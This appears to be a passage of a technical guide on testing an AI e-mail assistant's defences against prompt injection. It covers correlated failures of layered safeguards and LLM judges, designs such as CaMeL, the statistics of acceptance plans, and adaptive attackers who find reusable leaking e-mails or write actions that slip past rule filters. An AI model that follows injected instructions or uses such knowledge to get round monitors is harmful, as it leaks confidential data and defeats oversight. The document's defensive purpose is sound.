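One possible response is to suspend forwarding as soon as the gateway blocks something. This works well against an attacker who asks for confidential documents at random. The assistant's first attempt to send one has a 99% chance of being blocked, so the attacker has at most a 1% chance of getting anything, however many e-mails they send. Without the suspension, 10,000 e-mails would give them a 63% chance. But an attacker who asks only for unlabelled documents never triggers the suspension. Suspending forwarding also lets any outsider disable it for the whole company by triggering a single block.

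A better response is to reverse the default, so that the gateway releases only documents that somebody has cleared. An unlabelled draft then stays inside, but the gateway also refuses more legitimate requests. If a tenth of the 500 legitimate forwarding requests a day involve documents that nobody has cleared, the gateway stops 50 of them, twice as many as a 5% limit would allow.

### Common-cause failure

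Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several layers at once. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, separates the root cause, which explains why a part failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the same cause affected several parts. Two pressure sensors can break separately by chance, but if both take their readings through the same opening in a pipe, solids that plug the opening will stop both from measuring the pressure correctly. Rausand says that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff or location.

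The beta-factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which also defeats its partner. For two layers with the same failure rate p, the joint failure rate is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. For two layers that each fail 1 time in 100, facing 1,000 hostile e-mails a year, the results are:

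| β | Joint failure rate | Leaks per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 | 0.2 |
| 10% | about 1 in 900 | 1.1 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 | 5 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 10 |

At a β of 10%, shared causes account for more than 90% of the joint failures. In the basic model, a shared cause defeats every layer in the group, so a third or fourth layer of the same kind would barely help.

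The nuclear industry estimates such shares from decades of plant records. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related ratio, the share of failure events that disable both components in a pair. For one category of motor-driven pumps, the ratio is 1.07% overall and 3.47% for failures with an environmental cause, such as debris or extreme temperature. Even this industry is running short of data, as its database contains 164 common-cause events for 1997–2001 but only 13 for 2017–2020.

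An e-mail system has no comparable records, and its β depends on the attacker. Pumps fail from a shared cause by accident, but an attacker who has learned how the gateway works can write e-mails that exploit the gap in its rule, which pushes β towards 100%.

### Separately built software and models fail together

Having different people build each layer might help avoid common causes of failure. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this idea on conventional software. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random test cases.

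Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, more than one program would have failed on about 127 of the test cases. More than one actually failed on 1,255, and eight failed together on two of those.

The programmers made some of the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is not true when a computer rounds the numbers. At least two forgot one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first program failed in all 37 cases where the second did, so running both would have given no protection in those cases. Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that they are useless.

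Language models also share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. A company that replaces both its assistant and its checking model with better ones may therefore gain less than each model's individual improvement suggests.

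*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports the closest measurement to the e-mail system. It tested safeguards that examine an agent's proposed actions before they run. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 test actions that a safeguard should block. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of these actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. Nearly half of the actions that got past one judge also got past the other. A judge from a different company was not noticeably more independent.

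Adding a layer that worked in a different way helped much more. Yang combined one of the judges with 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for dangerous patterns. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, more than either judge, but the rules and the judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% obtained by multiplying their separate miss rates. The e-mail gateway's fixed rule is a reasonable partner for the assistant because it, too, works in a different way.

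Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the combination. The rules Yang added for cloud systems cut the rule layer's misses by 20% but caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through.

Yang's result for rules and judges applies only when nobody is trying to defeat them. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of cases about cloud systems and similar subjects, which the original rules did not target. On risky commands collected by another team, the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence.

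The miss rate also depended on how uncertain cases were counted. One judge flagged 47 of the 560 actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those actions counted as caught and 9.8% if they did not. The company's clause should therefore specify how to count a run in which the assistant asks an employee for confirmation.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested an attacker who adapts, by putting seven safeguards around a small open model from 2023 and optimising attacks against each one. A separate guard model, which classifies prompts and responses, reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. Another safeguard reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. A second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search effort, succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time. Combining the safeguards' separate results gave a prediction that the full stack would refuse 60% of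 harmless requests, but it refused 83%. The company should choose layers that work in different ways, but it then has to measure leaks and refusals on the assembled system.

### Taking the decision away from the model

The other approach is to arrange the system so that a misled model can't carry out the attacker's request. CaMeL, a design first published in 2025, does this by separating the plan from the data. Suppose an employee tells the assistant, "Send the signed contract to the lawyer named in Dana's message." One model receives only the employee's request and writes a short program that finds the message, extracts the address, finds the contract and sends it. A second model reads Dana's message but has no tools and can only return the address. Instructions hidden in the message therefore can't add a step to the program.

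They could still make the second model return the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and, as Yang describes it, checks permissions before every tool call. A policy could forbid sending a confidential file to an address taken from an outsider's message unless the employee confirms it. The protection depends on the quality of that policy, and the outsider can still corrupt information within a permitted step, for example by making a summary false. The design also rules out some useful requests, such as "Do whatever this customer asks", because the customer's message can't influence the plan.

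A simpler rule lowers the assistant's privileges to those of the least trusted source it has read. Once it opens an outsider's e-mail, it may do only what that outsider could do, so it can't open or forward confidential files. The assistant's failure rate then no longer affects whether this kind of attack succeeds, because even a completely misled assistant lacks permission to carry it out. Yang lists two related designs. FIDES tracks untrusted data through the system and enforces fixed policies on it, while Progent restricts which tools an agent may call and with what arguments.

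Lowering privileges interferes most with tasks that combine outside and inside information. An assistant that has read a customer's question can no longer consult the confidential contract to answer it. The company can limit this effect by handling each message in a separate session, so that reading one newsletter doesn't restrict the assistant for the rest of the day. The rule also depends on identifying the source correctly, since an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account gets the colleague's privileges.

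A third design leaves the decision with a learned component but puts a fixed check after it. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) examines a version in which a machine-learned component decides who may have access to what, and a small program then refuses anything on a list of forbidden requests. If the program works and recognises those requests correctly, the learned component can't grant any of them, even if an attacker completely controls that component. The program doesn't change decisions about other requests, so the learned component's mistakes on those go through.

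The protection therefore depends on somebody writing the list correctly. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati had one human author and three language models turn five public access policies into lists of forbidden requests. Between 50% and 70% of the entries based on an explicit restriction, such as "only X may do Y", were wrong, nearly always because another rule in the policy allowed what the entry forbade. The company could make the same mistake if one section of its policy allowed only the legal department to send contracts outside, while another allowed sales staff to send a contract to the customer who signed it.

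Without checking, the lists would have blocked between 16% and 78% of the access that the policies allowed. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati compared every entry with the complete policy and removed the wrong ones, after which the lists blocked no legitimate access. The comparison also has to find entries that match no request, since these protect nothing even though they never block anything by mistake.

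Their analysis also covers a check that receives incorrect information. If the check fails to recognise a forbidden request with probability ε, the chance of wrongly granting such a request can be as high as ε. Missing labels cause the same problem in the e-mail system. There, ε averages 1%, but it is 100% for an attacker who asks only for unlabelled documents.

### Tracking probabilities through an agent's tool calls

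Some safeguards have to use uncertain information. For example, a classifier may have to estimate whether an unlabelled file is confidential. The probabilistic reference monitor that Solko-Breslin and colleagues proposed in June 2026 can carry such estimates through several steps of a task.

In one example, an agent uses a redaction tool to remove sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends the combined file to an outsider. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive, file B has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The outsider receives sensitive data if A is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if B is sensitive.

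If all three are independent, file A contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and the total is

0.09 + 0.20 − (0.09 × 0.20) = 27.2%

The monitor instead assumes the worst case, in which the tool fails only on sensitive files, so file A contributes min(0.9, 0.1) = 10%. The worst case for the combined file is that A's and B's leaks never coincide, so their probabilities add up to 30%. If the policy is to block anything at 30% or above, the monitor blocks the file, while a monitor that assumed independence would send it.

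An exact worst-case calculation doubles in size with every added fact, so the method approximates it by tracking only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on recorded sequences of agent actions. On a set of shell-command tasks with a risk limit of 20%, it blocked all and only the actions whose worst-case risk was too high. A simulation that assumed independence missed 40% of those actions, and a monitor that turned each probability into a yes or no missed 28%. The average delay was 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on the two sets of agent tasks. However, the researchers generated the input probabilities at random and judged every method against the exact worst case, so the results show that the approximation is accurate, but not how many real leaks it would prevent.

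The monitor reduces the agent's usefulness more on longer tasks. As the agent combines more files, the worst-case probability can approach 100% even if each file carries little risk, and the monitor then has to block the action or ask a person. Somebody also has to describe in advance how each tool passes on sensitive data, which isn't practical for an agent that writes and runs its own programs.

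Applied to the company's two layers, with no assumption about how the assistant's failures relate to missing labels, the method would put the risk at min(1/100, 1/100), or 1 in 100. To guarantee 1 in 10,000 without assuming independence, the company needs at least one layer that achieves that rate alone, against an attacker who knows how it works. Withdrawing the forwarding tool whenever the assistant has read outside mail might qualify, if the gateway almost never treats an outside message as internal.

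## Acceptance testing: how many trials, how many failures

Suppose the company relies on its other safeguards for the rest of the protection and sets p*, the limit for the assistant alone, at 1 in 100. Item 5 of its clause requires the supplier to show, at 95% confidence, that the assistant meets this limit in each attack class. Both sides then need an acceptance plan, a rule fixed in advance for how many trials to run and how many failures to allow.

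The calculations below assume that testers draw each e-mail at random from a fixed population that both sides have agreed on, such as 20,000 e-mails the supplier has never seen, each containing hidden instructions. The calculations don't cover an attacker who rewrites e-mails after studying the assistant's replies.

### Plans that allow no failures

As with an attacker's repeated tries, the assistant gets through n independent trials without a leak with probability (1 − p)^n. The worst assistant that still meets the requirement has a failure rate of exactly p*. If that assistant has at most a 5% chance of passing, every worse one has an even smaller chance. The company therefore needs the smallest n for which

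(1 − p*)^n ≤ 0.05

For a limit of 1%, 298 trials are just too few, because 0.99^298 is 5.004%. One more trial brings it down to 4.95%.

| Highest failure rate allowed (p*) | Trials without a failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If no failures are allowed, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a limit p* takes about 3/p* trials, so a limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer trials. For a 1% limit, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number from 299 to 459.

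The chance that a passing assistant meets the limit depends partly on what suppliers are offering, so a pass at 95% confidence doesn't mean that chance is 95%. Suppose 100 assistants are on the market, of which 90 leak on 1.2% of hostile e-mails and ten leak on 0.1%. On average, 2.4 of the 90 and 7.4 of the ten pass the 299-trial test. About a quarter of the assistants that pass are over the limit, even though the test works as designed.

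### Upper bounds and plans that allow some failures

Testers can also report the result as an upper bound on the failure rate. The usual method is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It is the failure rate at which a result this good, or better, would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For x failures in n trials, the bound p_U is the solution of

Σ (from i = 0 to x) C(n, i) · p_U^i · (1 − p_U)^(n − i) = 0.05

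where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. With no failures, this reduces to p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A clean run of 299 trials gives a bound of 0.997%, just inside the 1% limit. A single leak in 299 raises the bound to 1.58%, and the assistant fails.

The same calculation shows how many trials the company needs if it wants to tolerate a few leaks:

| Leaks allowed | Trials needed for a 1% limit | Highest share of leaks that passes |
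|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.48% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 0.59% |

The measured rate has to be well below the limit to allow for chance in the test results. FIDO's 7% spoofing limit doesn't include this margin, so a reader that accepts ten spoofs in 150 attempts just passes, even though the upper bound on its true acceptance rate is about 11%.

Zero failures also can't show how far a component's failure rate is below the limit, because the lower bound on that rate is then zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. For example, an assistant that never leaks and one that leaks on 1 in 1,000 e-mails can produce identical test reports.

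A single failure can make a system miss its reliability target, as a language-model experiment shows. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, trained a small add-on that reads changes from a long log through a model whose weights stay fixed. Errors within one log might have a common cause, so Lee counted each log as one trial, which succeeded only if the system read all of its roughly 43,700 events correctly. The target was a success rate of at least 99%, at 95% confidence. The system passed by reading all 299 test logs correctly. On a new machine with 299 new logs, it misread one event in one log and missed the target. Lee then planned a separate test of 473 logs that allowed one failure. The system failed on one log and passed, with an upper bound of 0.999% on its failure rate.

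Across all three tests, 2 logs in 1,071 failed, or about 0.2%. A system with that true failure rate, a fifth of the limit, would pass a 299-trial test only 55% of the time, so a pass followed by a fail is unsurprising. But the extra test also gives weak systems another chance to pass. A system that fails on exactly 1% of logs would pass at least one of the last two tests 9.7% of the time, almost twice the intended 5%. Lee reports the results separately, so readers can see the failed attempt. A contract should state in advance how many retests it allows.

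### The supplier's risk

The 5% in these plans is the buyer's risk, the probability of accepting a component that is too weak. The supplier's risk is the probability that the buyer rejects a component that is good enough. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would pass the 299-trial plan with probability 0.999^299, or 74%, so the company would reject it 26% of the time.

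Statisticians plot the probability of passing against the true failure rate and call the result an operating characteristic curve. These are points on the curves for three plans with the same 1% limit:

| True failure rate | 299 trials, no failures | 473 trials, at most 1 | 1,049 trials, at most 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 0.05% | 86% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 99.9% |
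| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 57% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.003% |

A perfect test would pass every assistant with a failure rate up to 1% and none above it, so its curve would stay at 100% and then drop straight to zero. The curve for the 299-trial plan starts falling immediately. The curve for the 1,049-trial plan stays near 100% until about 0.2% and then falls steeply. All three plans give the buyer the same protection at the limit, so the extra trials mainly benefit suppliers with good products.

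A supplier that wants a 95% chance of passing needs a true failure rate well below the limit. That rate is about 1 in 5,800 for the 299-trial plan, 1 in 1,300 for the 473-trial plan and 1 in 400 for the 1,049-trial plan. The supplier may find it cheaper to pay for more trials than to cut the assistant's failure rate by a factor of 15.

Manufacturers negotiate over both risks when they sell goods in batches. *Optimum Multiple Sampling Plan Based on the Process Capability Index Cpy* (2026) describes a common approach, which is to fix two points on the curve, one for acceptable quality and one for poor quality. The company and its supplier could agree that an assistant with a 0.1% failure rate should pass at least 95% of the time, and one with a 1% failure rate should pass at most 5% of the time. The smallest plan in the earlier table that meets both conditions is 628 trials with at most two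 failures, which an assistant with a 0.1% failure rate passes 97% of the time.

The supplier's risk grows with the number of attack classes. The company's Annex A has at least four, and the assistant must pass the test for each one. If it leaks on 0.1% of e-mails in each class, it passes four 299-trial tests only 30% of the time. With 628 trials and two permitted failures per class, it passes all four 90% of the time. The buyer's risk doesn't grow, because an assistant that is too weak in one class still has at most a 5% chance of passing that class's test.

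The buyer's risk grows if the supplier can test many versions and submit whichever passes. Suppose a supplier has 20 versions that all leak on slightly more than 1% of e-mails, and tests each on a fresh sample of 299. The chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) describes how to choose instructions for a guardrail, a filter that blocks suspicious messages. The guardrail is an ordinary language model with written instructions for deciding what to block, and the researchers generate many versions of those instructions. Testing more versions makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by chance, so one of their methods divides the permitted buyer's risk by the number of versions. With 20 versions and a total risk of 5%, each bad version may have at most a 0.25% chance of passing,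 which takes 597 trials without a failure instead of 299. They then choose the passing version that lets the most harmless messages through.

Their other method rewrites the instructions after seeing earlier results. This could fit the instructions to the test, so Jawad and colleagues strictly limit how much information the search receives from the attacks reserved for certification. On four datasets, which included prompt injection and leaks of sensitive information, the selected instructions consistently kept missed attacks within the chosen limit on further test data. The guarantee assumes that future attacks come from the same population as the test attacks.

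### How nuclear sites test perimeter alarms

US nuclear sites test the sensors along their fences with plans of this kind. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes one in *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), a draft guide with a design goal of 90% detection at 95% confidence. A failure here is a missed intruder, so p* is 10%. For each stretch of fence, the site identifies the weakest point and the way of crossing most likely to succeed there, such as crawling, jumping or rolling. A tester tries to cross at that point 30 times, using a combination of methods, and the alarm must sound every time. If it doesn't, staff check the equipment for faults. If they find one, they repair it and run 30 new tests. Otherwise, they run ten more and accept the sensor if it has detected 39 of the 40 attempts.

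The 2023 draft has not replaced the October 1997 revision, *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997). The NRC's list of guides, *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*, last updated in September 2026, still gives the 1997 revision as the latest. Both versions contain the same testing plan. In a *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* of June 2020, the NRC called the 1997 revision technically out of date, including on testing and acceptance, but the 2023 draft kept the numbers.

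A sensor that detects exactly 90% of intruders has a 4.2% chance of detecting all 30 attempts, so the first stage provides the intended confidence. But the sensor has another way to pass. It misses exactly once in 30 attempts 14.1% of the time, and it then has a 34.9% chance of detecting all ten extra attempts. Its total chance of passing is

0.9^30 + (30 × 0.1 × 0.9^29) × 0.9^10 = 4.24% + 4.93% ≈ 9.2%

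The confidence level is therefore about 91%, not 95%. The NRC's table also accepts 48 detections out of 50. If every sensor with two misses in its first 40 attempts may try for that result, the 90% sensor passes 13.8% of the time and confidence falls to about 86%. The first extension would have worked if it had required 28 extra tests without a miss instead of ten, which would have kept the sensor's total chance of passing just under 5%.

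The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) and its Navy and Air Force counterparts require more attempts for each miss they allow. *Electronic Security System Acceptance Testing* (2023) requires 29 attempts with no misses, 46 with one, or 61 with two to meet the same goal. An older military specification treated 49 detections in 50 attempts as equivalent to that goal.

| Plan | Chance that a 90% sensor passes | Confidence level | Chance that a 99% sensor passes |
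|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 4.2% | 95.8% | 74% |
| NRC: 30 of 30, or 39 of 40 after one miss | 9.2% | 90.8% | 94% |
| USACE: 45 of 46 | 4.8% | 95.2% | 92% |
| Older military specification: 49 of 50 | 3.4% | 96.6% | 91% |

The NRC's second stage helps good sensors pass by weakening the protection against bad ones. The 49-of-50 rule is slightly stricter than the goal requires. It was also treated as equivalent to 98 detections out of 100 because the percentage is the same, but a sensor with a 90% detection rate passes the 100-trial test only 0.2% of the time. A contract that specifies "98% of attempts" without the number of attempts therefore leaves the confidence level unspecified.

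Testing at the weakest point is a good rule for any security component, but mixing methods of crossing in one set of tests can hide a weakness. Suppose a sensor always detects people who walk, run, jump or roll, but misses 30% of those who crawl. If only six of the 30 tests are crawls, the sensor still has a 12% chance of a perfect score. The NRC partly addresses this by recommending more tests of the method that is hardest to detect. The company's clause avoids the problem by applying p* to each attack class separately.

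The NRC also recommends testing the stretches of fence in random order. If testers always visited one stretch in the morning and another in the afternoon, and the sensors worked better in cool air, the first stretch could look better just because of when it was tested. The company should also randomise the order of its test e-mails across attack classes, because a hosted model may behave differently when the supplier's servers are busy.

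### Running the same e-mail many times

Writing 300 hostile e-mails takes work, so a supplier might write 30 and run each one ten times. If none of the 300 runs ends in a leak, the formula for independent trials gives an upper bound of about 1% on the leak rate. But runs of the same e-mail tend to end the same way. An assistant that always leaks on 5% of hostile e-mails and never on the rest has a 21% chance of getting through 30 e-mails without a leak, whether the tester runs each one once or ten times. With 300 different e-mails, its chance would be about one in five million.

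Most assistants fall somewhere between this and purely random failure. The correlation within an e-mail, ρ, measures how similar repeated runs of the same e-mail are. When ρ is 0, one run's result doesn't help predict the next, and when it is 1, all runs of an e-mail end the same way. With a 1% failure rate and a ρ of 0.5, an e-mail that caused a leak on one run has about a 50% chance of causing one on the next.

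If testers run each of n e-mails m times, the measured failure rate is about as precise as it would be with this many independent trials:

n × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 30 e-mails run ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same e-mail, the equivalent number of independent trials is 300 / 5.5, or about 55. If 55 independent trials produced no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 5.3%, more than five times the limit. The figure is only a rough guide when there are no failures, because the chance of seeing none also depends on how the failure rate varies from one e-mail to another.

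| Different e-mails | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent trials (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 55 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 59 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 150 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 |

The supplier can repeat the 30 e-mails any number of times, but the results are equivalent to at most 60 independent trials. At the same correlation, the 150 transactions in a FIDO spoofing test are equivalent to about 27 independent trials, because they come from only 15 fakes.

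Repeated runs help show whether failures are random or repeatable, but testers should do them separately from the acceptance test, which should run each e-mail once. Small rewordings of one e-mail can be almost as correlated as exact repeats, so testers shouldn't count 300 variations of one message as 300 trials unless they drew each one independently from the agreed population.

### Certificates for language models

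Researchers have begun to certify language models with the same bounds. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for defining the population. The tester describes possible situations as a graph of items, with links between related ones. The program picks items at random, inserts them into a template to make a prompt, and sends the prompt to the model. A separate judge, such as a text search or another model, decides whether the response is acceptable. To keep the trials independent, each run starts from the same state, and neither the model nor the judge may retain information from earlier runs. The program then computes an interval for the success rate, usually with the Clopper-Pearson method.

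For the e-mail assistant, the program could combine 10 hiding places for an instruction, 20 pretexts for sending a file, 15 types of document and 5 languages to produce 15,000 different e-mails. The company and the supplier could agree on the program without the supplier seeing the e-mails the company later draws from it.

In one of Chaudhary and colleagues' tests, models looked at simulated street scenes and answered whether a right turn was possible, which it always was. Qwen2-VL answered correctly 83.2% of the time in clear weather (interval 78% to 88%) but 6% of the time in heavy rain (interval 3% to 10%). A certificate for clear weather would therefore not have covered driving in heavy rain.

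The certificates should also state the raw counts. Chaudhary and colleagues report 200 samples per test, but the figure of 83.2% can't come from 200 yes-or-no results, because 166 correct answers would be 83.0% and 167 would be 83.5%. A reader with the number of trials and failures could recompute the interval and resolve the discrepancy.

Another test measured whether models reveal private e-mail addresses. Chaudhary and colleagues put random mixtures of known jailbreak instructions, which are written to make a model ignore its safety training, before text from the e-mail archive of the energy company Enron. When they took one response per prompt under the models' default settings, the interval for the leak rate was 1% to 6%. They also used BEAVER, a tool that calculates bounds on the probability of a violation across all of a model's possible responses to a prompt. For Qwen-3, a small open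 model, the average lower and upper bounds on the leak rate were 24% and 48%.

The two results differ because default sampling settings can make unlikely responses rarer or exclude them, whereas BEAVER includes every response to which the model gives any probability. According to *BEAVER* (2025), the violations that sampling rarely finds are among the many individually unlikely responses. A certificate based on sampled responses therefore applies only to the settings used in the test, such as those the company records in Annex C.

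Such a certificate also depends on the judge, whose verdicts the calculation treats as correct. If the judge misses a leak, the trial counts as a success. Chaudhary and colleagues leave the accuracy of judges to other research.

The largest gap in an acceptance test is that it doesn't cover prompts outside the population chosen for testing. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) gives a carefully limited example. It tested a program that turns plain-language descriptions into engineering models. The program ran with four different language models and had no failures in 604 cases. The failure rate is therefore below about 0.5% at 95% confidence, but only for cases drawn from that mixture of four models. If each model handled a quarter of the cases, a buyer who plans to use one of them has 151 relevant trials and an upper bound of about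 2%. Levy and Perl propose that a certificate for a high-risk system should either cover every kind of input or list the kinds it leaves out.

### An acceptance plan for the e-mail assistant

The company also has to test for wrongly refused requests, which item 6 of its clause limits to 5%. A test that allows no wrong refusals would be impractical. USACE's table gives 59 trials for a 5% limit, but an assistant that wrongly refuses 3% of legitimate requests would pass such a test only 17% of the time. If the test uses 1,000 requests and allows up to 36 wrong refusals, the same assistant passes 88% of the time, while one that wrongly refuses exactly 5% passes about 2% of the time.

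The plan below allows one retest, so each test has a buyer's risk of at most 2.5% to keep the total within 5%. For leaks, that takes 720 trials with two permitted failures, instead of the 628 needed for a single test at 5%.

> For each attack class in Annex A, the company draws 720 different e-mails at random from the agreed population, after the supplier has fixed the configuration in Annex C. The assistant processes each e-mail once, in random order. It passes a class if no more than two of the 720 trials end in failure, and it must pass every class. With the same configuration, the assistant then processes 1,000 different requests drawn at random from the population in Annex B, and passes if it wrongly refuses or fails to complete no more than 36 of them. The supplier may retake each failed test once, with newly drawn e-mails or requests. If the supplier changes the configuration first,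 it must retake all the tests. The company completes every planned trial before declaring a pass. The report gives the number of trials and failures for each test, including failed attempts.

An assistant that leaks on 0.1% of e-mails in each of four classes has an 86% chance of passing all the leak tests on the first attempt. If the supplier retakes any failed test without changing the configuration, the chance of passing rises to more than 99%.

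## Testing against attackers who adapt

The acceptance plan draws its e-mails at random from 20,000 that both sides have agreed on. Suppose one of the 20,000 makes the assistant leak every time and the others never do. The plan allows two failures in each class and this assistant can fail at most once, so it always passes. Its failure rate across the 20,000 is 0.005%, but an attacker who finds that e-mail succeeds every time.

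A test with randomly drawn attacks estimates their average success rate, but an attacker uses the best attack they can find. That attack can succeed far more often than the average, even when the test is recent and the testers are competent, as the rise in CAISI's measured attack success rate from 11% to 81% showed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger, adaptive attacks got past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection that had looked strong in earlier tests.

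### The highest rate an attacker can reach

A strategy is a rule for choosing each e-mail in the light of what happened to the earlier ones. If S(k) is the set of all strategies that use at most k e-mails, the stronger requirement is

max over s in S(k) of P(at least one failure | s) ≤ p*

One trial is now the attacker's whole campaign, so p* must be a limit per campaign. For the company's complete system, 1 in 10,000 per e-mail corresponds to about 1% for a campaign of 100 e-mails.

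Random sampling can't establish this, because the best strategy may not be in the sample. A fifty-word message with 10,000 possible words in each position has 10^200 versions, and no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. If none of 299 random e-mails works, that supports a weaker claim, that at most about 1% of the e-mails in the population always work. In a population of 20,000, that could still be about 200 e-mails.

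Testers can learn more by restricting the set of strategies. If the set is a short list, they can test every entry. The company could also define the attacker as a program that writes an e-mail, reads the reply, revises the e-mail and gives up after 100 tries. Each complete run of the program is then one trial, provided the assistant retains nothing from earlier runs. If 299 runs all end without a leak, the program's chance of success is below 1% at 95% confidence. This test takes 29,900 e-mails. The result applies only to that program, and a better program or a person may still succeed.

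### Attacks that work again

The random assistant and the repeatable assistant both leak on 1% of hostile e-mails, but the repeatable one always leaks on the same ones. Suppose an attacker sends a different e-mail each time, at $1 a try, until one works, and then sends that one again.

| | Random assistant | Repeatable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Average cost of the first leak | $100 | $100 |
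| Highest failure rate for any one e-mail | 1% | 100% |
| Leaks if the attacker sends the successful e-mail 1,000 more times | about 10 | 1,000 |
| Average cost of each further leak | $100 | $1 |

Searching takes the same effort in both cases, but it helps the attacker only against the repeatable assistant. Item 4 of the company's clause assumes that the attacker can rehearse on their own copy of the product. If the assistant is repeatable, they can do all their searching on that copy, and the first e-mail that reaches the company will work unless the company's settings change the outcome. The budget of 100 tries then gives no protection, because it counts only e-mails that reach the company. The same e-mail may also work against every other customer of the supplier.

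The company's clause already applies p* to each attack class separately, and a short calculation shows how much a limit on the average alone could hide. If class i makes up a share wᵢ of the test and fails at a rate pᵢ, the average is

A = Σ wᵢpᵢ

and any single class can have a failure rate as high as A/wᵢ. With 20 classes of equal size, an average of 1% is compatible with 19 perfect classes and one that fails 20% of the time.

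A limit on the average leak rate is still useful, because an assistant could leak at just under the limit for each class. Testing it may also require no extra trials. An assistant that passes all four of the company's leak tests at the first attempt has leaked at most eight times in 2,880 trials, so the 95% upper bound on its average leak rate is about 0.5%.

Neither limit prevents reuse, since a class with a 1% failure rate may contain a few e-mails that always cause a leak. Testers should therefore rerun every e-mail that caused a leak, perhaps ten times in new sessions. If an e-mail's true failure rate is 1%, it has only a 0.4% chance of causing two or more leaks in ten runs, so an attacker could almost certainly reuse any e-mail that does.

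### Zero successes in 720 runs

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask the user to approve most actions. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the actions instead. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, it published the results of several tests in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

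Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios and withheld them from Anthropic. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm outside the test, for example by stealing data or money. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Two other Claude models had the same result.

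How much this shows depends on how independent the runs are. If all 720 were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario always ended the same way, the test would amount to 72 trials, and the bound would be 4.1%. With a correlation of 0.5 within scenarios, the bound would be roughly 2.3%. A buyer who needs a rate below 1% would accept the product under the first assumption and reject it under the other two.

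The test also provides little evidence of how much auto mode contributed. With the permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, there were two successes in 2,160 runs. If auto mode had stopped nothing, there would still have been about a 14% chance of no successful attacks across the three models, assuming independent runs. One probable reason for the low rate is that Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody adapted them to the newer models, so the test measured how well they carried over.

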